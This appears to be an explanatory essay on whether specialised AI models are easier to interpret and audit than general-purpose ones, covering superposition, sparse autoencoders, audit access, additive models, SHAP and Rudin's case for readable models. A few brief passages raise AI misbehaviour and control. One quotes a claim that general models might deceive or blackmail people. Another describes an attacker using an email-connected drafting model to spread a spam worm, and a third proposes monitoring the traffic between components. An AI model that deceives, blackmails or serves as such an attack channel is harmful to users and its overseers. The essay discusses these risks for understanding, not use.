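# Specialised and general-purpose AI models: which are easier to interpret and audit?

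## What counts as a specialised, an interpretable and an auditable model?

Interpretability research studies how AI models arrive at their outputs. AI auditing checks whether those models, and the organisations behind them, meet stated criteria. Both matter most when a model's output affects someone's medical treatment, loan or liberty. In these settings, people often claim that a model built for one domain, such as radiology or credit scoring, is easier to explain and audit than a general-purpose model. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because "specialised", "interpretable" and "auditable" each have several meanings.

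### Five models for one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to buy some AI, and vendors offer it five products.

A simple example of a specialised model is a risk score that uses ten input variables to estimate the chance that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. To build it, a statistician uses the records of past patients to find a weight for each variable. The score is the sum of the variables multiplied by their weights, and it should be high for the patients who came back and low for the rest. The weights are the model's parameters, meaning the numbers set during training. This is called supervised training because each example comes with the right answer, in this case whether the patient came back.

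The tumour detector also comes from supervised training, on scans where radiologists have marked the tumours. Unlike the risk score, it is a neural network, which consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple fixed function (for instance, turning negative totals into zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. The activations change with every scan, while the parameters stay the same. Such a network can have millions of parameters, and none of them has a meaning as plain as "the weight for age". Still, the detector and the risk score are both single-task models, because their developers trained them from the start to predict one defined outcome.

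Labelling scans is slow, expensive and takes clinical expertise, which is why developers turned to foundation models, according to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*. The hospital's third option is a domain foundation model for medical images. Its developers used self-supervised training, which doesn't need labels. For example, they can hide part of an image, have the network fill in the gap, and compare the result with the original. RETFound, a model for eye images, was trained this way on about 1.6 million retinal photographs and scans, according to the benchmark *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* A hospital can adapt a model like this to many jobs with far fewer labelled examples. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* lists grading diabetic eye disease and estimating glaucoma risk among them.

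A language model with extra training on clinical text is an adapted general-purpose model. It first learned to predict missing or upcoming words across a huge and varied body of writing. Its developers then fine-tuned it, which means they continued the training on clinical data, adjusting the existing parameters instead of starting again. This extra training can be extensive. MedSigLIP, a medical version of a general image-and-text model, was fine-tuned on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text, about twenty times the number of images used to train RETFound.

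The last product is a general chatbot with a page of instructions to answer only medical questions from staff. The instructions restrict the product but change none of the model's parameters, so the hospital is using the same model that writes poems and computer code elsewhere.

| Product | Kind | Training data | Use | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-variable risk score | Single-task model | Patient records with one known outcome | One prediction | A sum that fits on a card |
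| Tumour detector | Single-task model | Scans with radiologists' markings | One prediction | Neural network |
| Medical-image model | Domain foundation model | Medical images, mostly without labels | Many imaging tasks | Large neural network |
| Clinical language model | Adapted general-purpose model | Broad text, then clinical text | Many clinical text tasks | Very large neural network |
| Chatbot with medical instructions | Restricted product | Broad text | Medical questions only | Very large neural network |

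### Narrow in what respect?

A vendor could call any of the five models specialised, meaning that its training data came from one field, that its developers trained it for one task, or that the customer may put it to only one use. The tumour detector is narrow in all three respects. RETFound was trained on data from one field but is used for many tasks. The chatbot is narrow only in its permitted use. "Specialised model" is therefore best used only as an umbrella term for single-task, domain foundation and adapted models.

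Published definitions of specialised and general-purpose models differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and treats every foundation model as general-purpose. RETFound fits neither description well because it performs many tasks, all of them related to the eye. The classification of fine-tuned models is also disputed. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) still counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose after fine-tuning for a single prediction task.

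A model with a narrow use is also not necessarily small or simple. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine judge generality by the number of tasks that outsiders can ask a system to perform in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025). They point out that a system offering a single service, such as content recommendation, may contain trillions of parameters. A buyer who knows only that a product does one thing therefore knows very little about whether anyone can understand how it works.

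### Understanding and explaining

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model computes its outputs, but researchers don't use the word consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some treat interpretability as a precondition for explaining a model, some treat explanation as a precondition for interpretability, and others use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. Zhong proposes separating what an observer understands from the account that someone builds and gives to another person. For example, a statistician who fitted the ten weights in a risk score understands the score, but a patient who sees the same weights on a screen may understand nothing. Someone has to check whether the patient understands them.

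Some models need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no single definition of an interpretable model fits every field, but that such a model usually has constraints on its form. For example, it might use only a few variables, or its output might never fall as a certain variable rises. The risk score is inherently interpretable because a doctor can redo the sum by hand. The hospital would need a post-hoc explanation for the tumour detector, which a separate method produces after the developers have built the model. One common kind is a heat map showing which parts of a scan affected the output most.

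A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model even when it predicts the model's outputs well. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, with race among the variables, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula containing race can come close to the scores even if COMPAS itself makes no use of race. The formula might copy the outputs, in other words, without being a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model actually computed. (Rudin does not claim to know what COMPAS computes. It is proprietary, which is part of the complaint.)

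Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. Many methods alter the input, for example by masking a word, and see whether the prediction changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as a condition of faithfulness, that the model encountered such alterations in training. If it never saw masked text, its response to a masked word may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences.

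An explanation can be faithful to a model that makes wrong predictions. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish checking whether a model's predictions match what happens in the world from checking whether an explanation matches the model. For example, a hospital could have a perfectly faithful explanation of a tumour detector that misses half the tumours.

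### Looking inside a neural network

Researchers who study a neural network's internals look for features, which are patterns in its activations that represent something, such as "kidney stones". Many individual units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so they can't each be read as a single feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a chest X-ray model, starts from this premise and, like much recent work, uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the features.

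An SAE is a second, smaller network that reconstructs the activations of the model under study as a combination of a few features from a long list. Because it can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to respond to a single concept. Such a feature is called monosemantic. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an SAE with about 16,000 features on MedGemma, a medical adaptation of Google's Gemma language model. About 77 of those features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

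In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the 1,536 numbers that BiomedParse, a domain foundation model, produces for each medical image. Those numbers mean nothing to a clinician. Their preferred SAE had 8,192 features, about 160 of them active for an average image. Ten features recovered 87.8% of the full representation's performance at recognising anatomy. A second AI model wrote a description of each of the 100 clearest features, and a separate copy of that model, shown the images, picked the right description out of five for 70 of them. No clinician checked the descriptions. When Wesp and colleagues gave BiomedParse random parameters, which removed everything it had learned, some SAEs could still rebuild its numbers quite accurately, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found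 anything meaningful in a network's activations.

Much of this effort may be unnecessary. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are readable with better tools and a modern network design. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looked at what neurons in language models add to the output rather than what activates them, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. If they are right, large networks are less tangled than most of the SAE literature assumes.

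### Auditing without understanding, and the reverse

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, by someone able to report failure. Researchers disagree about who qualifies as an auditor. Bengio and colleagues accept an organisation's own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most advanced models, requires a third party with deep access to non-public information.

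Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the information behind the outputs, such as raw scores, and white-box access adds the model's internal activations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers to see how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more for this estimate than access to the model's internals, but that access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off false responses as the model's own.

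Hospitals already audit models by their results. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a single-task model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second version is proprietary and adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the site, where 0.5 is chance. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences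 beyond those that followed the groups' underlying sepsis rates. They needed patient records for this audit, but did not need to trace how the trees produced each score.

The first version of Epic's model shows the opposite combination. It was a penalised logistic regression, which is a weighted sum like the ten-variable risk score, so anyone with the weights could have worked through it. But it was also proprietary. Rudin uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated to follow and for models that their owners keep secret, and a simple model can still be secret. Hospitals could at least test the results. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the outside tests and found 0.65. When a bank turns someone down using an equally simple formula, the bank may understand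 the formula completely, but the applicant has neither the weights nor the records of other applicants needed to check it.

### Three claims in one

The claim that specialised models are easier to explain and audit is really three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Narrower models are easier to understand inside.** For simple models this depends on whether a person can follow the formula, and for neural networks on whether narrow training gives clearer features. Restricting the use cannot help, since the hospital's chatbot has the same parameters with its medical instructions as without them.
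2. **Narrower models are easier to test from outside.** Here a restriction might help, if it holds, because the auditor has fewer kinds of input to cover. It matters just as much whether each output has a right answer, and whether the auditor can get hold of the records that contain it.
3. **Narrower models are easier to explain to the people concerned.** This depends on the patient or the loan applicant as well as on the model, and an explanation that satisfies the statistician may be no use to either of them.

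## Why might a narrower model be easier to explain?

Most people who argue for narrow AI make claims about safety or testing, and very few say that a narrow model's internals are easier to understand. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) come closest in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They write that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically", meaning by tracing the computation itself, and list this alongside fewer dangerous capabilities and easier verification. This is one of their reasons for studying how to build narrow models, but their experiments don't test it.

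El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that generality puts auditability, among other things, at risk. They argue mainly that engineers can define what a specialised system should do and then check whether it does it. This argument is about testing a system from outside.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have both said that narrower AI systems are less dangerous, though neither mentions understanding how the systems work. In a New York Times passage reposted by Goforth in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Marcus wrote that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software won't deceive or blackmail anyone, because "their operating parameters are much narrower". Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2024 that general-purpose systems are potentially the most dangerous if misused, but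 become "much more innocuous" when developers specialise them to know only about some specific questions, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed building advanced AI as a large collection of separate services, each with a bounded task. He expected the services to stay opaque: "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception." Drexler claims "functional transparency" for this design, meaning that people can know what information goes into a component, what its developers trained it to do and what it passes on, without knowing how it computes its output.

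Only one of the five suggests that a narrower model may be easier to interpret. The argument for this has to be assembled from premises that these authors and others leave mostly implicit. A narrow model might need fewer concepts, which would overlap less inside it. Its field might supply a vocabulary for naming those concepts, and its developers might be able to specify its purpose exactly. If a large system consists of narrow models, people might be able to study them one at a time.

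### Fewer concepts, less overlap

The first premise rests on superposition, which a toy model with two neurons can illustrate. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each feature is a direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the origin. When a feature is present, the point moves one unit in that direction. Later layers detect a feature by measuring how far the point lies along its arrow. If only one feature is present, the reading for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If several are present, their contributions to each reading add up.

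Two features fit perfectly because their arrows can be at right angles. The cosine of 90 degrees is 0, so neither feature affects the reading on the other.

Five features can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, but the network can space them evenly around a circle, in order from A to E, 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so when A is present, its neighbours B and E each have a reading of 0.31 although they are absent.

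| Features present | Reading on A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network can correct most of this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. The top row then shows A alone, at 0.69, and the second row shows A and B, at 1.00 each. But in the bottom row, A and C both disappear, and the network detects B, which isn't there.

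How much this interference matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one input in a thousand. A network that avoided all interference by storing only two features would miss at least one of the other three in about 30 inputs in a thousand, so overlap is clearly better. If each feature were present in half of inputs, two or more would coincide in 81% of inputs, and the network would do better to store fewer features without overlap.

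The overlap makes the network harder for a person to read, even when it barely affects how well the network works. If A's arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activations are the numbers in the top row of the table. The neuron therefore responds to all five features, and someone who looked at it alone would see them mixed together. A network that needed only two features could give each its own neuron, so a narrower model might be easier to read.

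### Does breadth cause the muddle?

The toy model also shows a weakness in the argument, because crowding depends on the number of concepts relative to the number of dimensions, and developers usually give broader models more dimensions. Five concepts in two dimensions are more crowded than a thousand concepts in a thousand dimensions. The concepts in a small tumour detector could therefore be more crowded than those in a huge chatbot.

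A narrow task can also require a great many concepts. Drexler's example is translation, a single task with text as input and output. To translate as well as a skilled person, a system would have to know about human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects, so restricting it to translation hardly limits what it has to represent. Drexler expects even a model that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from training on mathematics as well.

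However, adding tasks may add fewer concepts than one would expect. Drexler describes a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a system for one pair (278 million), and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations in different languages. The model apparently reused much of what it had learned instead of storing a separate set of concepts for each language.

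A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even without crowding. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this behaviour, which researchers call polysemanticity, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. If we rotate both arrows by 45 degrees in the earlier example of two features at right angles, the features still don't interfere with each other. But each arrow now lies halfway between the two neurons' axes, so each feature changes both neurons' activations by 0.71, up or down. Removing concepts would not fix this kind of mixing. Michaud and colleagues also note that nothing in some network designs favours features that line up with neurons.

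Developers cannot always get a narrow model by training on narrow data. Michaud and colleagues found that, in an artificial task, networks learned one narrow skill only when the training data also covered simpler skills.

### Most neurons in general models may have one job

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things comes from a specialised model, the image-recognition network Inception v1. The neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when explaining why neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across many neurons.

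Cammarata, who helped produce the early evidence on Inception v1, now thinks researchers misread it. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with modern design changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. These results count against the overlap argument, which implies that a network short of room will mix unrelated concepts.

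The results for language models are more striking because these models are broad. In 2023, a project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as "one thing", and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

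Two other studies had similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described with as few neurons as SAE features, so training a second network to find features doesn't make the description shorter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, although some had several unrelated roles. Given a short description of a neuron, a second AI model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text.

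Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong, so examining one neuron is not enough to find out which facts the model encodes. The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a patient researcher could still interpret them.

Some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, just as someone could know what most of the words in a book mean and still have read almost none of it.

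A larger model does give a person more to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. All 23 were general language models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. It does suggest a better argument for narrow models. If a narrow task allows a smaller model, a person has fewer parts to read, whether or not each part is any cleaner.

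None of these studies compared a general model with a narrow one, so narrow models could still have less overlap. But if most neurons in a model trained on nearly everything have one main function, broad training doesn't inevitably make a network too tangled to interpret, and the overlap argument is much weaker.

### A known vocabulary

Before examining a chest X-ray model, a radiologist can list many of the features they are likely to find, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Nobody could write such a list for everything a chatbot might represent. A feature that matches an entry on the radiologist's list is easy to name, and a doctor can check the name against the images that activate the feature.

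Networks don't have to use textbook concepts, though. The V shape wouldn't appear in a glossary of cars or cats. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron makes sense once its history is known, but nobody would have listed it in advance. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron didn't mention "John", because what connects them is the neuron's effect on the output.

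A worse problem for an auditor is that a field's vocabulary is much more useful for confirming that a model uses the expected concepts than for discovering that it uses others. Suppose the hospital's tumour detector has learned to rely on a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of its images. The auditor would badly want to find that feature, but no radiology textbook has a word for it.

The vocabulary also comes from the field, so an auditor who cares only about chest X-rays can use the same list on a general-purpose model's response to a chest X-ray and ignore the model's unrelated capabilities.

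### A purpose that someone can specify

El-Mhamdi and colleagues put more weight on specification, which they define as stating precisely what a component does well and what it can't do safely. Specification can be very powerful in ordinary software. Many programming languages have type systems, which are rules about the kind of data each piece of code accepts and returns. With the richer type systems, a computer can prove that code meets parts of its specification before anyone runs it.

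It is hard to prove that a learned model behaves correctly. Engineers can use cryptography to prove that a company trained a model on the data it named, without revealing the data. But such proofs only work for properties that people can write down, which excludes "correct" moderation of hate speech.

Some tasks are too complicated to specify, and for others people disagree about what the right result is. The authors measure this complexity by the length of the shortest program that could decide whether another program meets the specification, and they report a conjecture that for many tasks it would take more than a million lines of code. Their examples of tasks that are hard to specify include content recommendation, drafting emails and translation. A product that did only one of these would still be specialised by their definition, so a narrow task can be hard to specify. The hospital's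 readmission score, by contrast, is easy to specify because the patient either comes back within 30 days or doesn't. Drexler notes that developers built good translation systems without formally defining translation, since the training data and the scoring rule defined the task implicitly.

Where people can't agree on a specification, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and how. They point out that societies never found a formula for the correct punishment of a crime, and instead wrote rules for making and changing the law. Specifying the decision process may make a system more accountable, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

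Specialisation also has a drawback, which follows from Stein's paradox, a result in statistics about estimating three or more quantities at once. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities, each with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and gets 2, 1 and 2. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves. The James–Stein method instead multiplies them all by 1 − 1/(2² + 1² + 2²), or about 0.89, which gives 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. Whatever the true values are, this method has a lower expected total squared error than treating each quantity separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this as a real argument for learning from pooled data. They reply that pooling can take far more computing power and gives attackers more opportunity to plant false data and to identify people by combining records. They could have added that the guarantee covers only the total error,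 so a hospital that cares about one of the three quantities might get a worse estimate of it.

The other drawback they mention is overadaptation. They call it hypertelia, a term from biology that describes, for example, a deer whose antlers have grown too heavy for it. A tool fitted too closely to one setting may fail in another.

Michaud and colleagues observe that most domain-specific models today are general models with further training. Bengio hopes that a specialised model "doesn't know everything about the world", but a model built this way fits that description only if the further training removed its broader knowledge, which fine-tuning alone does not guarantee.

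### Studying one module at a time

Software engineers have long divided complicated systems into modules so that they can test each one without understanding the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and much modern software now relies on it. Engineers can also give each module only the access it needs. A model that reads scans does not need the internet or a webcam, and withholding them limits the damage a fault can do.

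Unlike SHA-256, a neural network is not a short published procedure, so putting it in its own module makes it easier to test but doesn't make its parameters easier to read. People do gain knowledge of its limits. Drexler argues that information missing from a component's training and inputs will be missing from its outputs, and that a vision system will reliably lack the ability to prove theorems. This reasoning applies to models with narrow training, but not to a restricted chatbot, whose training data included almost everything.

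Testing modules separately can also miss what happens when they are connected. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a language model that drafts replies may look harmless until someone connects it directly to an email account, which lets an attacker use it to spread a spam worm. Drexler accepts that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected ways, and suggests monitoring the traffic between them. If a system that organises food production calls on a service for making neurotoxins, rather than services for cooking and delivery, an alarm should go off, even if nobody can explain how any of the components work.

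## When is a specialised model simple enough to read in full?

Some models are small enough for a person to read every part and work out any prediction by hand. Nearly all of them are single-task models for tabular data, which has one row per person or case and one column per input variable, such as age or income.

The simplest readable model is a rule list, a series of if-then statements. The reader goes down the list until a rule applies, and that rule gives the prediction.

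A point score adds up whole numbers of points given for certain facts about a person. According to Rudin, doctors have developed hundreds of these scores, and the form dates back to at least 1928. A score from that year for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". Anyone who reads the score can see this flaw, which is a good argument for models that people can read.

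A generalised additive model is more flexible. It replaces each weight in an ordinary weighted sum with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the input variables, β₀ is a fixed starting value, and each f is a curve that turns one variable into a number. The curve for age might fall until 40 and then rise, a pattern that a single weight can't represent. Someone who has looked at the graphs of all p curves has seen the whole model. A popular modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds each curve from many small decision trees.

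### A loan application worked by hand

Simple scorecards based on logistic regression still dominate much of regulated lending, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). Suppose a bank uses an additive model to predict whether an applicant will default. One applicant has high credit card balances and some missed payments, but a long credit history.

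| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 |
| High card use | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | +1.1 |
| Long credit history | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.6 |

The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%.

A loan officer can check a lot here. If missed payments had lowered the score, the officer would know something was wrong with the data. Postcode isn't in the sum, so it can't have affected the result directly. Missed payments triple the odds of default for every applicant, because e^1.1 is about 3. Without them, this applicant's score would have been −1.7 and the probability of default 15%.

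The officer can't tell from the sum whether +0.9 is a precise estimate or mostly noise. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) say that estimating the uncertainty of an EBM's curve usually means refitting the model many times, which makes it hard to know which variables matter. They propose a method that needs less computation.

The sum is easy to read only because no variable changes the effect of another. Suppose high card use is a mild warning sign in people who pay on time but a severe one in people who have missed payments. An additive model adds the same amount for both groups. The bank could fix this by adding a term worth +0.8 for applicants with both problems. If nothing else changed, this applicant's score would rise to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. But anyone who wants to know the effect of high card use must now check two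 terms, and the answer depends on the applicant's payment record. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that could each have such a term.

Leaving out interactions between variables can make a model less accurate. In Koike (2026, *BAM*), an EBM with only single-variable curves had a root-mean-square error of 99.8 on a dataset of bike rentals. Adding pair terms reduced the error to 49.4, presumably because the morning rush hour matters on working days but not on Sundays. However, the software allows five pair terms per variable by default, so a model with 13 variables could have 65 surfaces to read as well as 13 curves.

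Koike also complains that an EBM's graphs are often so jagged that practitioners can't compare them with what they know about the field. His alternative makes every term a single smooth hill or valley over two variables. A model with fifteen of these terms, which someone might actually read in full, had an error of 66.0 on the bike data. It was less accurate than the EBM with pair terms but much more accurate than the one without.

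### Shapley values for the same loan

Most models have no such terms to read, so developers often use a post-hoc method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It applies a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players, treating the input variables as the players and the score as the payout.

The calculation starts with the average score in a reference group. It then reveals the applicant's variables one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. A variable's Shapley value is the change from revealing it, averaged over every possible order.

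Suppose 30% of the bank's applicants have high card use, 20% have missed payments and 50% have a long history, independently of each other. The average score from the original three-term model is then −2.0 + 0.27 + 0.22 − 0.30 = −1.81. Because that model has no interactions, the order doesn't matter, and each Shapley value is the applicant's term minus the average of that term.

| | Model's own term | Shapley value |
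|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2.00 | −1.81 |
| High card use | +0.90 | +0.63 |
| Missed payments | +1.10 | +0.88 |
| Long credit history | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines. The model's term for missed payments is relative to someone who has missed none, while the Shapley value is relative to the average applicant. If the bank used only refused applicants as its reference group, and 80% of them had missed payments, the Shapley value for missed payments would drop from 0.88 to 0.22 without any change to the model. The choice of baseline therefore matters when a lender has to give its main reasons for a refusal.

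Interactions cause a different problem. In the version with the extra +0.8, compared with a reference applicant who has none of the three characteristics, high card use adds 0.9 if it comes before missed payments in the order and 1.7 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.3, which matches no term in the model. Paying off the cards would lower the applicant's score by 1.7, so the Shapley value understates the effect.

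SHAP can even give credit to a variable that the model doesn't use. Suppose the bank also records late fees, which everyone with missed payments has paid and nobody else has. Some versions of SHAP fill in the unrevealed variables using applicants who match on the revealed ones. Revealing the late fee then also reveals the missed payments, so whichever is revealed first gets the whole 0.88, and each averages 0.44. This is close to Rudin's objection to ProPublica's formula for COMPAS, in which race could stand in for other variables. Other versions fill in the unrevealed variables from the whole reference group. They correctly give the late fee zero, but they have to run the model on impossible applicants, such as people with late fees and no missed payments.

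### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin mainly argues that people accept these problems unnecessarily. Developers use a complicated model because they expect it to be more accurate, and then need a second method to explain it. Rudin says that for tables with meaningful columns, simple and complicated models often don't differ significantly in accuracy, and the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Rudin recommends that developers decide which constraints make a model understandable in their field, then search for an accurate model that meets them.

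Rudin argues that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist in many cases because data are finite. If a bank tests two models on 1,000 applicants and they get 80% and 79% right, the gap is smaller than the sampling error of either figure, about 1.3 points. Usually a great many models fall within such a margin of the best one. Rudin calls them the Rashomon set and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. As evidence, Rudin points out that algorithms that produce very different kinds of model often perform about equally well on the same data. The argument doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists, and Rudin presents it as a theory that has not yet been confirmed.

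Finding the simple model can also be hard work. One approach is to minimise

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting errors by at least one percentage point. A computer can't try every possible list, so the algorithm CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly seek the sparsest model take significantly longer to train.

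CORELS produced Rudin's best-known example, a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list's rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information by Rudin's count. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

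The comparison counts against COMPAS more than against complicated models in general, because COMPAS isn't a machine learning model, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A readable model can still be objectionable. The rule list predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, including those with no criminal record, though a defence lawyer can at least see that rule and argue about it.

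In 2018, the company FICO ran a credit-scoring contest in which the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. According to Rudin, the black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models on FICO's data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model.

Rudin adds that reading a model can make it more accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it.

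### The asthma patients

The most famous case of people finding a model's mistake by reading it dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But people who read a rule-based model trained on the same data found that it had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

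The pattern in the data was real. Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, it would have withdrawn the care that made them low-risk. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody had noticed.

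Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model with pair terms on 46 input variables from the records of about 14,000 patients. Its AUROC was about 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's, which averages many decision trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but now the doctors could see this on a graph and remove or redraw the term.

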